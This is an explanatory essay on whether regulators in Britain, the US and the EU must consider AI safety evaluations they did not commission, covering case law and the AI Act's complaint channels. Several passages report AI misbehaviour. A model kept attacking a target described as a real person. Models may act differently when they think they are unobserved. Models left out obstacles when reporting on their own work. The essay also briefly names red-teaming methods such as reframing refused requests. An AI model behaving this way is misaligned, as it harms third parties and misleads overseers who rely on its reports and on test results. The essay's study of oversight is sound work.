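# Whether regulators must consider third-party safety evaluations of AI systems they did not commission

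## Who tests AI systems and who rules on them

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a structured test of what the system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The companies that build AI systems evaluate their own products and publish the results. Outsiders also run evaluations, including specialist firms and non-profits that the companies invite in, government institutes, university researchers, campaign groups and sometimes competitors. Some of these outside evaluations reach a regulator that did not commission them, and occasionally one contradicts what the developer reported. Whether the regulator is legally required to consider such evaluations is a question of administrative law, the law that governs how public bodies make decisions. Regulators of chemicals, pesticides and wildlife have faced versions of this question before, but it is fairly new for AI because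 the tests and most of the regulators' powers are new.

### What an evaluation is

Researchers usually test a model (the trained program underneath a product such as a chatbot) by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. What they look for varies from test to test.

A capability test measures what a model can do. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a capability test for chemistry. It has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, many of them "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help someone make a medicine or a poison. Scale tested about 30 leading models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models typically answered about half of the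 questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't be trained on them and then answer from memory.

A behaviour test examines what a model does when it has other options. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one on Mythos 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, after agents running on that model had tried to attack an outside target during an earlier exercise. The institute's researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model kept attacking at the same rate, even when it had answered that the attack would do harm. Behaviour tests are especially hard to rely on because a model may act differently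 when its input looks like a test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has publicly warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe they are unobserved.

A safeguard test measures whether the protections around a model work, especially whether it refuses requests it should refuse. Testers can submit dangerous requests and count the refusals. They can also try to get round the refusals through role play, misleading instructions or repetition, a practice known as red-teaming. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes both methods and a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single prompts and refusal rates can miss a lot. A model may decline a request at first and comply after the user has reframed it five times, so the score depends partly on how long the tester persists.

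Throughout the field, test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. They can reword the prompt, connect the model to the internet or other software, give it further training on the subject, or break its safeguards before they start. In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute admitted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had a long way to go before it could claim to reach the ceiling of what a determined user might get out of a model. A low score may therefore mean that the model cannot do the task or that the tester did not try hard enough. A high score will overstate the model's ability if the tester refined the prompts on the same tasks used to produce the score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart. The institute also thought the science too young for any outside evaluation to certify a system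 as safe, and described a result as a snapshot.

### What the developer publishes

A developer reports its own test results in a system card, the safety document published with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, deceptive behaviour, and safeguards. The blogger thezvi quoted its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI placed both models in the release above its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. It found that they were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. It also found that they resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards) less well, so it adjusted their refusals.

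A developer's own tests don't always come out in its favour, but the same company chooses the tests, runs them, and writes the conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, describes the company's pre-release evaluations and gives the company's own judgement that the model shows no new worrying traits. Outsiders can seldom check such judgements, and NPR found that companies sometimes give few details of how they reached their results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and that neither governments nor anyone else outside could verify them.

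### Who tests from outside

A third-party evaluation is one run by someone other than the developer, whoever pays for it. The testers closest to the developers are contracted evaluators, who work by agreement with the company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, are non-profits of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Developers do not always pay these evaluators. METR reports that it takes no payment from AI companies, though it receives free use of their products.

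Contracted evaluators have the advantage of seeing a model before the public does, but in return they accept the developer's timetable. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The UK institute estimated that its most thorough tests, with expert red-teaming and studies of human users, can take several weeks. Much outside testing before release is therefore quick, and problems that take longer to find are more likely to be discovered after release.

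Government institutes also test AI systems. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. In May 2026, the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

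Both institutes depend largely on the companies' goodwill. The British one has no legal power to compel a developer to hand over a model. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, its access proved fragile that September, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The American institute has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one's, and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Unpublished official tests cannot publicly confirm or contradict anyone else's.

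University researchers and campaign groups mostly work without an agreement with the developer. They test what any customer can use, or they download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the trained program. Governments can also do this, as CAISSI did when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These researchers and groups have no deadline and need nobody's permission to publish, but they usually cannot see a model before release or switch off the safeguards of a closed one. They also sometimes face legal risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommended safe harbours, meaning legal protection for third-party evaluators who test in good faith.

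The last group is rival developers. A competitor has the skill and computing power to test a model thoroughly, but it profits if the model does badly. A rival evaluation is one done by a competitor or any other body with a stake in the developer's failure, including some campaign groups.

Nearly all third-party safety evaluations of AI systems are uncommissioned from a regulator's point of view, because the regulator deciding the matter neither ordered nor paid for them. The term covers professional work too, so for a regulator in Brussels it includes a METR report that OpenAI arranged and a test by the British government. University groups and campaigners differ in that the developer did not ask for their tests either, so no one with an official role is expecting the results.

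### Who decides

The institutes test AI systems but do not regulate them. The UK government wrote at the outset that its institute "is not a regulator", would not label any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The American institute, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and evaluations on the page describing its work, but no power to approve or forbid a model. The page also lists a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments.

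In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both crash-tests cars and sets their safety standards. Its researchers analyse the test data and share it with the public, and nobody has to persuade the agency to consider its own findings. In AI, the people who test systems and the people who rule on them mostly work in separate organisations, so testers have to get their findings to the decision-makers, who then have to consider them.

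Which regulator rules on an AI system depends on the place and the product. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. National authorities in the member states supervise most other uses of AI under the Act, such as software that ranks job applicants. The United States has no general federal regulator for AI. The safety pact that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies unveiled in September 2026 is voluntary. The binding rules on advanced models come from states, including California and New York, which enforce them through attorneys general and state agencies. Agencies that supervise particular sectors, such as cars, medicines or banks, also keep their ordinary powers when a product contains AI, and Britain relies mainly on these sector regulators.

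These bodies differ widely in what they can order. For the most advanced general-purpose models, though, the developer usually decides whether to release them. The regulator judges whether the company has met its obligations, often after the model is already in use, and is most likely to receive third-party tests at that stage.

### Two tests of one model

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a new model with a system card that includes a test on a dangerous laboratory task, one a person would need to get right to make a toxic agent. The developer's staff asked the model for help with the task 200 times. Graders counted a response as usable if it would have moved a person of modest skill closer to success, and they found no usable responses. The developer concludes that the model offers no meaningful help.

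AI developers publish test results for their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model focused on the life sciences, includes tests on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments.

Some weeks after the release, a university group reads the system card and tries the same task. Nobody has hired the group, and it has no contract with the developer or connection with the regulator. It reports usable help in 6 of 40 attempts. The group sends a paper describing its method and results to the regulator that supervises the developer, with a covering letter pointing out that the results differ from those in the system card.

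The two results could differ without anyone having lied. The university group may have worked harder on its prompts, continued after a refusal where the developer's staff gave up, or connected the model to a search tool. The two sets of graders may have had different ideas of "usable". The developer may have changed the model between its own test and the release. The group may also have made a mistake, by grading too generously or by scoring the model on the tasks it had used to refine its prompts. Chance is possible too, but unlikely with numbers this far apart. The regulator probably cannot tell from the two documents alone which of these happened.

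The regulator has now received the letter and the paper, which evaluates a model already on the market. If the law imposes a duty to consider, meaning an obligation to examine evidence before deciding, it would be unlawful for an official to file the paper unread. The official could still read it carefully and conclude that its grading is too poor to rely on. But unless the regulator has a decision to make about the model, it may be unclear what the paper is supposed to be considered for.

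A duty to answer would require the regulator to tell the university group what it decided about the paper and why. Without that duty, the group may hear nothing and not know whether the regulator rejected its work, lost it, or acted on it privately.

A bare duty to consider the paper does not require the regulator to believe it. Officials who have read both documents must still decide how far the 6 of 40 should move them from the developer's 0 of 200. Some statutes in other fields go further and forbid a regulator to ignore existing evidence that is better than the evidence it relies on, which could matter a great deal if the university's test turned out to be the better one.

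An official could read the paper, reply to its authors, find it fairly convincing, and still lawfully decide to wait for a repeat of the test. Depending on its powers, the regulator might ask the developer for the records behind the 200 attempts, have someone repeat the test, or restrict the model. A request for records takes some of the developer's staff time, while a restriction based on a flawed paper could do serious and undeserved damage.

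If the same paper, with the same numbers and method, had come from the developer's main competitor, the regulator would have good reason to check the grading more closely. It is less obvious that the regulator would have any reason not to read the paper.

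## What it means to be bound to consider evidence

A legal duty to "consider" evidence can require a lot of a regulator or almost nothing, because the word covers several obligations. People who agree that regulators should have to consider outside tests may therefore want quite different laws. The hypothetical university paper found usable help in 6 of 40 attempts, compared with the developer's 0 of 200, and each obligation would require a regulator to treat that finding differently.

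### Six positions a regulator can be in

A regulator that is free to ignore evidence breaks no law by deleting the group's email. Its officials may still read the paper, and good ones probably would. Sometimes, however, a statute forbids officials to consider a factor, and an official who lets it influence the decision acts unlawfully. For instance, a statute that told the regulator to judge models on safety alone might bar it from considering the developer's share price.

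A regulator that must receive evidence has to accept it and keep it. The university group gets a reference number, and the paper goes into a register, where it may sit unread. The register is still useful because it records when the regulator received the paper. According to Tomlinson, Meers and Somers-Joce (2023), in *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps*, an English court deciding whether a public body informed itself properly disregards information that came to light after the decision, unless the body should already have known it.

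A duty to consider goes further, because it requires an official to read the paper carefully enough to understand its method, and with some willingness to change their mind. But outsiders can't tell whether an official privately rejected a paper after careful reading or never opened it, which is the main weakness of a duty to examine on its own.

Under a duty to answer, the regulator might write that it discounted the paper because the graders had counted answers that a person of modest skill could not have followed. The group can then publish its grading sheets, and a judge can check the regulator's reason. Explaining a decision differs from replying to the person who sent evidence, because a regulator can publish a long explanation that never mentions the paper.

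A legislature can also fix the weight of evidence in advance. It might provide that an independent result prevails when it conflicts with the developer's, so the regulator would have to start from 15 per cent rather than zero. But a fixed weight does not reflect how good the test was. A rule that counted every attempt equally would pool the two results into 6 of 240, or 2.5 per cent, which would describe neither test if the two teams had prompted the model differently. Statutes that require the best available evidence are more flexible, because the regulator still has to judge which evidence is best.

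Finally, the law may require the regulator to act on evidence, for instance by demanding the developer's records whenever a credible outside test contradicts a system card. The regulator keeps much of its discretion because it decides which tests are credible. Without the credibility condition, a competitor could start an investigation by writing a paper that contradicts the card.

These positions don't always build on one another. A regulator can reply to every letter without examining the enclosures, and a duty to act need not include a duty to explain. Where no statute settles the matter, any duty comes from the general law on public decisions. Judges have developed that law mostly in disputes unrelated to AI, including ones about schools, supermarkets, seatbelts and a microscope.

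### Information, relevance and weight in British law

In 1976 the voters of Tameside, near Manchester, elected a council that wanted to keep selective entry to its five grammar schools. The previous council had planned to end selection that September, and the Education Secretary ordered the new one to carry out that plan. He could legally do this only if the council was proposing to act unreasonably. The argument in court was largely about whether anyone could fairly choose pupils for 240 grammar school places in the time left.

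In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside MBC*, which the minister lost in the House of Lords, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken "reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information". He thought the minister had probably known too little about the facts. He also pointed out that schools in places as far apart as Lancashire and Barnet already chose pupils from reports and records, much as the council proposed.

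Later courts have applied this duty of inquiry narrowly. Tomlinson and colleagues explain that the public body decides how, and how far, to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Claimants sometimes win on this ground. Birmingham City Council lost a case in 2021 because it had moved to take over a woman's property without inspecting the inside or asking for documents about who lived there. Claimants also still plead the duty as a ground of its own. The High Court (2025), for example, considered a council's alleged breach of it separately from irrationality.

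In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police, which had used automated facial recognition in public places, had not done all it reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force had neither checked the software itself nor obtained independent verification. The claim succeeded under the equality duty, a statutory obligation on public bodies to have regard to discrimination, so the ruling doesn't transfer directly to safety tests. Still, the force broke the law by leaving a question about an algorithm to its supplier.

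In a case about Heathrow airport, the UK Supreme Court (2020) addressed the related issue of whether a decision-maker must consider a particular factor. Friends of the Earth argued that the Transport Secretary had unlawfully left out the Paris Agreement on climate change when he adopted a policy in favour of a third runway. The court adopted an established distinction between factors that a statute requires a decision-maker to consider, factors that it forbids them to consider, and factors that it leaves to their choice. Even where there is a choice, leaving out a factor is unlawful if it was "so obviously material" that the omission was irrational.

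Irrationality is hard to prove. British lawyers call it *Wednesbury* unreasonableness, after a 1947 case, and Lord Diplock described it in *Tameside* as conduct that no sensible authority would have chosen. The UK Supreme Court added that officials do not have to consider and consciously reject every factor that might conceivably be relevant. The Transport Secretary had considered the Paris Agreement and concluded, on the advice of the independent Climate Change Committee, that existing climate legislation covered it. The court called this view plainly rational. It declined to say whether he would have broken the law if he had never considered the agreement.

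A regulator whose statute doesn't mention outside tests can choose whether to consider the university paper, unless ignoring it would be irrational. The paper has a fair claim to attention, much stronger than that of an anonymous post with three screenshots, because it repeats the task on which the developer's reassurance rests and gets a different answer. A regulator that had sent the paper to a government testing institute and followed the institute's advice would probably withstand a legal challenge, much as the Transport Secretary did.

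The Heathrow reasoning is difficult to apply to tests of AI systems because the Paris Agreement was a subject for the minister to consider, whereas the paper is one piece of evidence on a subject. The regulator could say that the relevant factor was whether the model helps people make toxic agents, that it considered this at length, and that it has no duty to read every document on the point. That answer is strong if the unread paper only repeats what the regulator knew, but weaker if the paper casts doubt on the test the regulator relied on, because Lord Diplock's question about reasonable steps then becomes relevant again.

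British judges leave the weight of a factor almost entirely to the decision-maker. The House of Lords confirmed this in 1995, in *Tesco Stores v Secretary of State for the Environment*. Tesco and a rival, Tarmac, both wanted to build a superstore in Witney, and Tesco had offered £6.6 million for a relief road. The minister chose Tarmac's site and gave the offer little or no weight. Lord Keith said that courts decide whether a factor is relevant and the decision-maker decides its weight, which a court can overturn only if it is irrational. Lord Hoffmann dismissed the distinction between giving a factor very little weight and giving it none as "scholasticism". He added that an authority goes wrong if it forgets a relevant factor, or wrongly believes that the law or official policy prevents it from considering one. Tesco lost, and on the same reasoning a British court would be very unlikely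 to order a regulator to prefer the university's figure to the developer's.

### Reasons in American law

American federal courts examine an agency's explanation more closely. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, they set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and an agency can fail that test by overlooking an important aspect of the problem. The best-known statement of this rule is in the US Supreme Court's *Motor Veh. Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Ins* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, but repealed the requirement in 1981. The agency's governing statute directed it to consider "relevant available motor vehicle safety data".

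The agency argued that people would detach the automatic belts. Even if that was right, the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, and all nine US Supreme Court justices held that this omission was unlawful. The Court added that agencies do not have to consider every conceivable alternative. This agency had to consider airbags because they were already part of the rule it was repealing and it still thought they worked.

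The seatbelt part of the case, which the justices decided five to four, bears more closely on AI tests. Surveys of drivers whose cars had automatic belts showed that belt use had more than doubled. The agency refused to generalise from them because those cars had devices that prevented driving with the belts undone, and their buyers were not typical. The majority accepted that this was a question for the agency's expertise. An AI regulator would probably get the same latitude if it doubted that a university's prompts resembled what real users type.

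The agency still lost, because the majority held that doubts about the surveys and a claim of "substantial uncertainty" were not enough to justify a repeal. The agency had to explain the evidence it had, connect that evidence to its choice and, in general, justify deciding before it had looked for more. The Court also refused to consider reasons that lawyers first raised during the litigation. The four dissenters thought the agency's explanation about the belts, though "by no means a model", was adequate, so judges applying the same test can disagree about how much explanation is enough.

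When an American agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and invite comments from anyone. The Supreme Court stated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the agency must consider and respond to significant comments. These can include criticism of test data. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent emission limits for cement plants back to the Environmental Protection Agency, partly because the agency had not answered an expert critique of the tests behind them. A manufacturer had submitted the critique, but its commercial interest did not excuse the agency from replying. This is the closest general American law comes to requiring agencies to answer evidence they did not commission, although they normally reply in the published explanation of the rule and may answer many comments at once.

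The rule is very different when someone asks an agency to enforce the law against a particular product. Prisoners facing execution in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the use of certain drugs for lethal injection because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused and gave reasons. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should presume that they cannot review a refusal to enforce. It reasoned that an agency must choose which violations deserve its limited money and staff, that inaction does not usually coerce anyone, and that the decision resembles a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

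Congress can displace the presumption by giving the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. The US Supreme Court pointed to a labour law under which the Labor Secretary "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about a union election, and must sue if he finds probable cause to believe there was a violation. The drug statute authorised investigations but did not require them, so the presumption held. *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* (Sunstein, 1985) set out a range of grounds on which courts could still strike down failures to enforce the law or issue regulations.

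A petition for a new rule gets more protection than a request for enforcement. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five of the nine justices held that courts can review an agency's refusal to start making a rule, although they must be highly deferential. The EPA had declined to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, citing several policy reasons, such as the risk of interfering with the president's climate diplomacy. The majority held that reasons for refusing had to rest on the Clean Air Act. It distinguished the case from *Chaney* on the grounds that agencies refuse rulemaking petitions less often, usually for legal reasons, and have to explain themselves publicly when they do. A university group that wants an American agency to look at its paper may therefore do better to ask for a general rule on laboratory assistance than for action against one model.

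### Careful examination in EU law

EU courts impose a duty of care on the Commission, which requires it to examine the evidence and give reasons for its decisions. The leading case, *Technische Universität München* (C-269/90), began when the Technical University of Munich imported an electron microscope from Japan and claimed the customs duty exemption for scientific instruments. The Commission refused because it thought a European manufacturer made an equivalent one. In 1991 the Court of Justice struck down the refusal, holding that the Commission had a duty to examine "carefully and impartially" all the relevant aspects of the case, to let the university present its views and to give adequate reasons.

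The Commission had followed the opinion of a group of experts, but the court found nothing to show that the group's members understood the scientific fields in which the university would use the microscope, or had consulted anyone who did. Careful examination therefore involves competence as well as effort. If the Commission's AI Office gave a paper on wet-laboratory tests to officials who knew only software, anyone entitled to complain could raise a similar objection.

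*Automec II* (T-24/90) shows the limits of the duty. Automec, an Italian car dealer, complained to the Commission that BMW had broken competition law by refusing to keep supplying it, and the Commission declined to pursue the complaint. In 1992 the Court of First Instance, then the lower EU court, held that the Commission did not have to open an investigation into every complaint and could set priorities according to the Community's interest. The Commission still had to examine carefully the facts and legal points the complainant had raised, and to give reasons for rejecting the complaint that the court could review.

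An American court would presume that it could not review such a refusal. The difference arises partly because EU competition rules gave complainants a formal status and a right to an answer. Someone who merely sends the Commission a document lacks that status, so testers' legal position depends largely on whether the AI Act gives them a way to become complainants.

### The kind of decision, and who can sue

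These cases suggest that the same paper can be strong or weak evidence for legal purposes, depending on what the regulator is doing when it arrives. If an American agency is drafting a rule on biological risk, the paper is a comment, which the agency must answer if it is significant. A regulator deciding whether to approve a product must base its decision on the evidence, so a paper that contradicts the applicant's test bears directly on that decision. Medicines agencies often make such decisions, but AI regulators seldom do, because developers usually release advanced general-purpose models without anyone's approval.

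Courts give the least help with enforcement. British judges review decisions not to investigate but rarely overturn them. In *Corner House* (2008), for instance, the House of Lords upheld the Serious Fraud Office's decision to drop an inquiry into arms deals with Saudi Arabia. A regulator can also put off a decision, which leaves a court little to examine except the delay.

Even a clear duty is of limited use to people who cannot enforce it. In the United States, a claimant must have suffered or be facing a concrete injury that the agency's conduct caused. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), where medical associations opposed to an abortion drug argued that the agency's decisions had made them spend money on their own studies. The Court replied that an organisation cannot gain a right to sue through such spending. A university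 group that spent a year testing an AI model could not sue on that basis either. Massachusetts had been able to sue the EPA because rising seas were taking its coastline.

Britain has more generous rules on who can sue. A claimant needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and the courts regularly hear cases brought by campaign groups, such as Friends of the Earth's challenge over Heathrow. Claimants must also act promptly, generally within three months, which is difficult for a group that doesn't know whether the regulator has made a decision. In the EU, someone whose complaint the Commission formally rejects can challenge the rejection. Other outsiders normally have to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually, which campaign groups can rarely do.

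If a regulator restricts a model because of a bad paper, the developer can go to court and usually has the money to do so. A competitor may also find it easier than a university to show a financial stake. A regulator worried about litigation therefore has more reason to fear acting on an outside test than ignoring one, whatever the quality of the test.

### A paper dismissed in one sentence

Suppose the regulator responds only, "We have read the university group's paper, and it does not change our assessment." Nobody can say that it ignored the evidence, but whether it has met its duty depends on the country and on the decision it is making.

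In Britain, a regulator's decision that gives a third-party safety evaluation only one sentence would probably survive a legal challenge. In *Bolton Metropolitan District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1995), a dispute over a large shopping centre, the House of Lords held that a minister must have regard to every material consideration but need not mention them all. His reasons must address the main issues in dispute, but if they omit one, a court will infer that he overlooked it only when everything else points overwhelmingly to a different decision. A regulator that mentions the evaluation is in a stronger position than one that doesn't. The Law Gazette took *Bolton* and *Tesco* together as a sign that courts should be extremely unwilling to interfere with planning decisions.

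A longer sentence might be riskier for the regulator than the bare one. If the regulator wrote that it "cannot take account of tests by outside parties", it would make the mistake Lord Hoffmann described by treating a relevant matter as legally out of bounds. If it wrote that the group's grading was too generous, it would give a rational ground for attaching no weight to the paper, and a court would be unlikely to examine whether the grading was in fact too generous. The bare version shows neither a legal mistake nor a rational ground.

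A claimant's better argument would be that the regulator did not inquire enough. The two tests gave sharply different results, and the regulator may have the power to call for the developer's records, so a reasonable regulator would arguably have asked for them before siding with the developer. Birmingham lost its property case on roughly this ground. The argument is harder here because the regulator already had a test with five times as many attempts, and the court would ask only whether it was irrational to decide without further inquiry, not whether further inquiry would have been sensible.

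In an American rulemaking, the sentence gives no reason, so it would be vulnerable in court if the paper was significant. Judges would probably defer to the regulator if it said that the university's method didn't reflect real use, but it would have to say so at the time. If the regulator used the same sentence to reject a request for enforcement against one model, *Chaney* would usually prevent a court from reviewing the refusal. In the EU, a formal complainant who received the sentence would have a good chance of winning by arguing that neither the complainant nor the judges could tell why the complaint had failed.

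A challenger who wins in court may still not change the outcome, because a court that finds the regulator's reasoning inadequate normally sends the matter back to the regulator. The regulator may then change its mind, or reject the paper again with a proper explanation. After *State Farm*, the Transportation Department reconsidered and, in 1984, issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection unless enough states passed laws requiring seatbelt use.

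## What AI law requires in 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed AI statute in force. How regulators must treat an outside test depends on whether it concerns a finished AI system, such as a chatbot, or the general-purpose model underneath. Regulators must take complaints about systems into account, but most outsiders have no right to complain about models. The hypothetical university paper on the dangerous laboratory task concerns a model.

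The Act dates from June 2024. Its first formal amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

### Complaints about AI systems

Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products already on sale. According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, complainants do not need a specific interest in the matter. University researchers and campaign groups can therefore complain, and apparently rival developers can too.

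Authorities must take these complaints into account "for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities". Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces this wording from the official text. The duty to consider complaints applies to the authority's work as a whole and does not require a decision about the product in the complaint. For example, an authority could seriously consider a complaint about one hiring tool but spend the year inspecting others.

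Regulation 2019/1020, a general EU law on product checks, requires market surveillance authorities to choose their checks according to risk. They must weigh possible hazards, the company's past record, consumer complaints, and information from "media and other sources" that might indicate a breach. They must therefore consider an uncommissioned evaluation of this kind if it reaches them, even if nobody files it as a complaint.

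If a national authority can inspect four of the thirty hiring tools on its market this year, and a university test finds that one of the thirty marks down applicants with foreign degrees, the authority must weigh that finding when it chooses which tools to inspect. It may still choose four others because they have more customers or worse records. The regulation also requires authorities to set up procedures for following up complaints and reports, but authorities decide what those procedures involve, so a researcher might get a full reply in one country and an automatic receipt in another.

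Once an authority is investigating, it may use "any information, document, finding, statement, or any intelligence" as evidence, whatever its format, under Article 14 of the regulation in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024). This includes tests by outsiders. Because the wording is "may", the authority can also leave such tests aside at this stage, subject to the general duty to examine a case carefully.

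When a company presents a report or certificate from an accredited testing body, meaning one whose competence a national accreditation body has checked, the authority must take "due account" of it. The rule works only in the company's favour, because it covers reports that the company's own products conform to EU requirements. The authority has no equivalent duty to consider a university's report that the same product fails. The rule does not fix how much weight the company's report must receive, so the authority could discount it after finding that the laboratory had tested an older version of the software. The rule would not help a developer that offered only its system card.

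The company also has more rights than the complainant at the end of the process. An authority that finds a product in breach must require the company to correct the problem. It must state the exact grounds for any measure and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before taking it. If the authority decides to do nothing, the regulation does not require it to give the complainant an explanation. Under EU data protection law, by contrast, an authority must tell a complainant about the progress and outcome of a complaint. Steptoe describes the rights under the AI Act as limited by comparison.

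There are also fewer grounds for complaint for now, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules on stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. The Act singles out these systems because they affect people's safety or rights, for example in hiring or education. Lewis Silkin calls the postponement the most consequential of the Omnibus's changes. Until the rules start, researchers who find that a hiring tool discriminates may struggle to name a provision of the Act that the company has broken, although equality and data protection law still apply.

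### Complaints to the AI Office

The Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for enforcing the Act against many of the best-known AI products. Under the text the Council of the EU (2026) published, the office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance. It also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A complaint about a leading developer's own chatbot therefore usually goes to the AI Office.

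The office may use its powers after receiving an Article 85 complaint, even before it opens an investigation. It can open one only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and even then it does not have to. If it opens proceedings and finds no breach, it must close them by a formal decision, but it need not issue any decision on a complaint that never leads to proceedings.

It is unclear how far the duty to weigh information from "media and other sources" binds the AI Office. The new Article 75a gives the office the powers of a market surveillance authority and lists the provisions of Regulation 2019/1020 that carry over, including those on costs and transparency. Article 11 of that regulation, which contains the duty, is not on the list. Someone who files a formal complaint can argue that Article 85 itself requires authorities to take complaints into account, but someone who has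 only emailed a paper to the office has a weaker argument.

A national authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises can ask the office to assess the matter. The office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must tell the authority that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not.

An outside group could try to benefit from this by persuading a national authority to adopt its test. The authority's request must describe the facts and name the provisions that the company has allegedly broken, so a paper that already does both would be easier to use than one that reports only a percentage and leaves the authority's lawyers to work out which rule it bears on. The reply would go to the authority, and the Council of the EU text does not require the authority to pass it on.

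### Three channels and a gap

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares the three channels the AI Office has opened for reporting suspected breaches. For safety tests, the important difference is whether a channel covers Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, the rules on general-purpose models.

| Channel | Who may use it | Covers Articles 53 to 55? | Anonymous? | What the sender can expect |
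|---|---|---|---|---|
| General complaints tool | Anyone | No | No | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the office's remit |
| Downstream providers' channel | Companies whose AI systems use a general-purpose model | Yes | No | The same, plus a promise to examine the information |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider or deployer | Yes | Yes | A secure inbox for progress and follow-up questions |

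Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones. Developers must evaluate these models and assess and mitigate their risks. If the university's 6 of 40 is right and the developer's 0 of 200 is wrong, the developer may have failed to do this properly. But according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the general tool is not for complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The group could use it to report that a chatbot hides that it is a machine, but not that the model inside the chatbot helps people make toxic agents.

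Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, includes companies and public interest organisations among the possible users of the general tool, so campaign groups can easily reach the office on the subjects the tool covers. A lawyer might argue that the tool is too narrow, because Article 85 allows complaints about any infringement of the Act. The Commission would probably answer that Article 85 concerns market surveillance authorities, whereas the Commission enforces the model rules under a separate part of the Act. In that part, Article 89 gives only downstream providers, the companies that build systems on general-purpose models, a right to complain.

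Downstream providers have more options than the general public. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to explain why they qualify, give reasons and, where possible, attach evidence. The university's paper could serve as that evidence. The group might look for a start-up that uses the model and is willing to complain. The group might itself qualify if it had released a tool built on the model, though the Commission would probably be sceptical of a tool created just to qualify.

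The start-up may well refuse, because the outsiders with the clearest right to complain about a model also depend on its developer. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, Uuk (2026) warned that a company that complained about its supplier might face worse access to the model, higher prices or the loss of the service. He asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default, but the final rules do not expressly provide for this. PPC Land also reports that the company complained about can obtain access to the file, and that the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for 10 years after closing the file.

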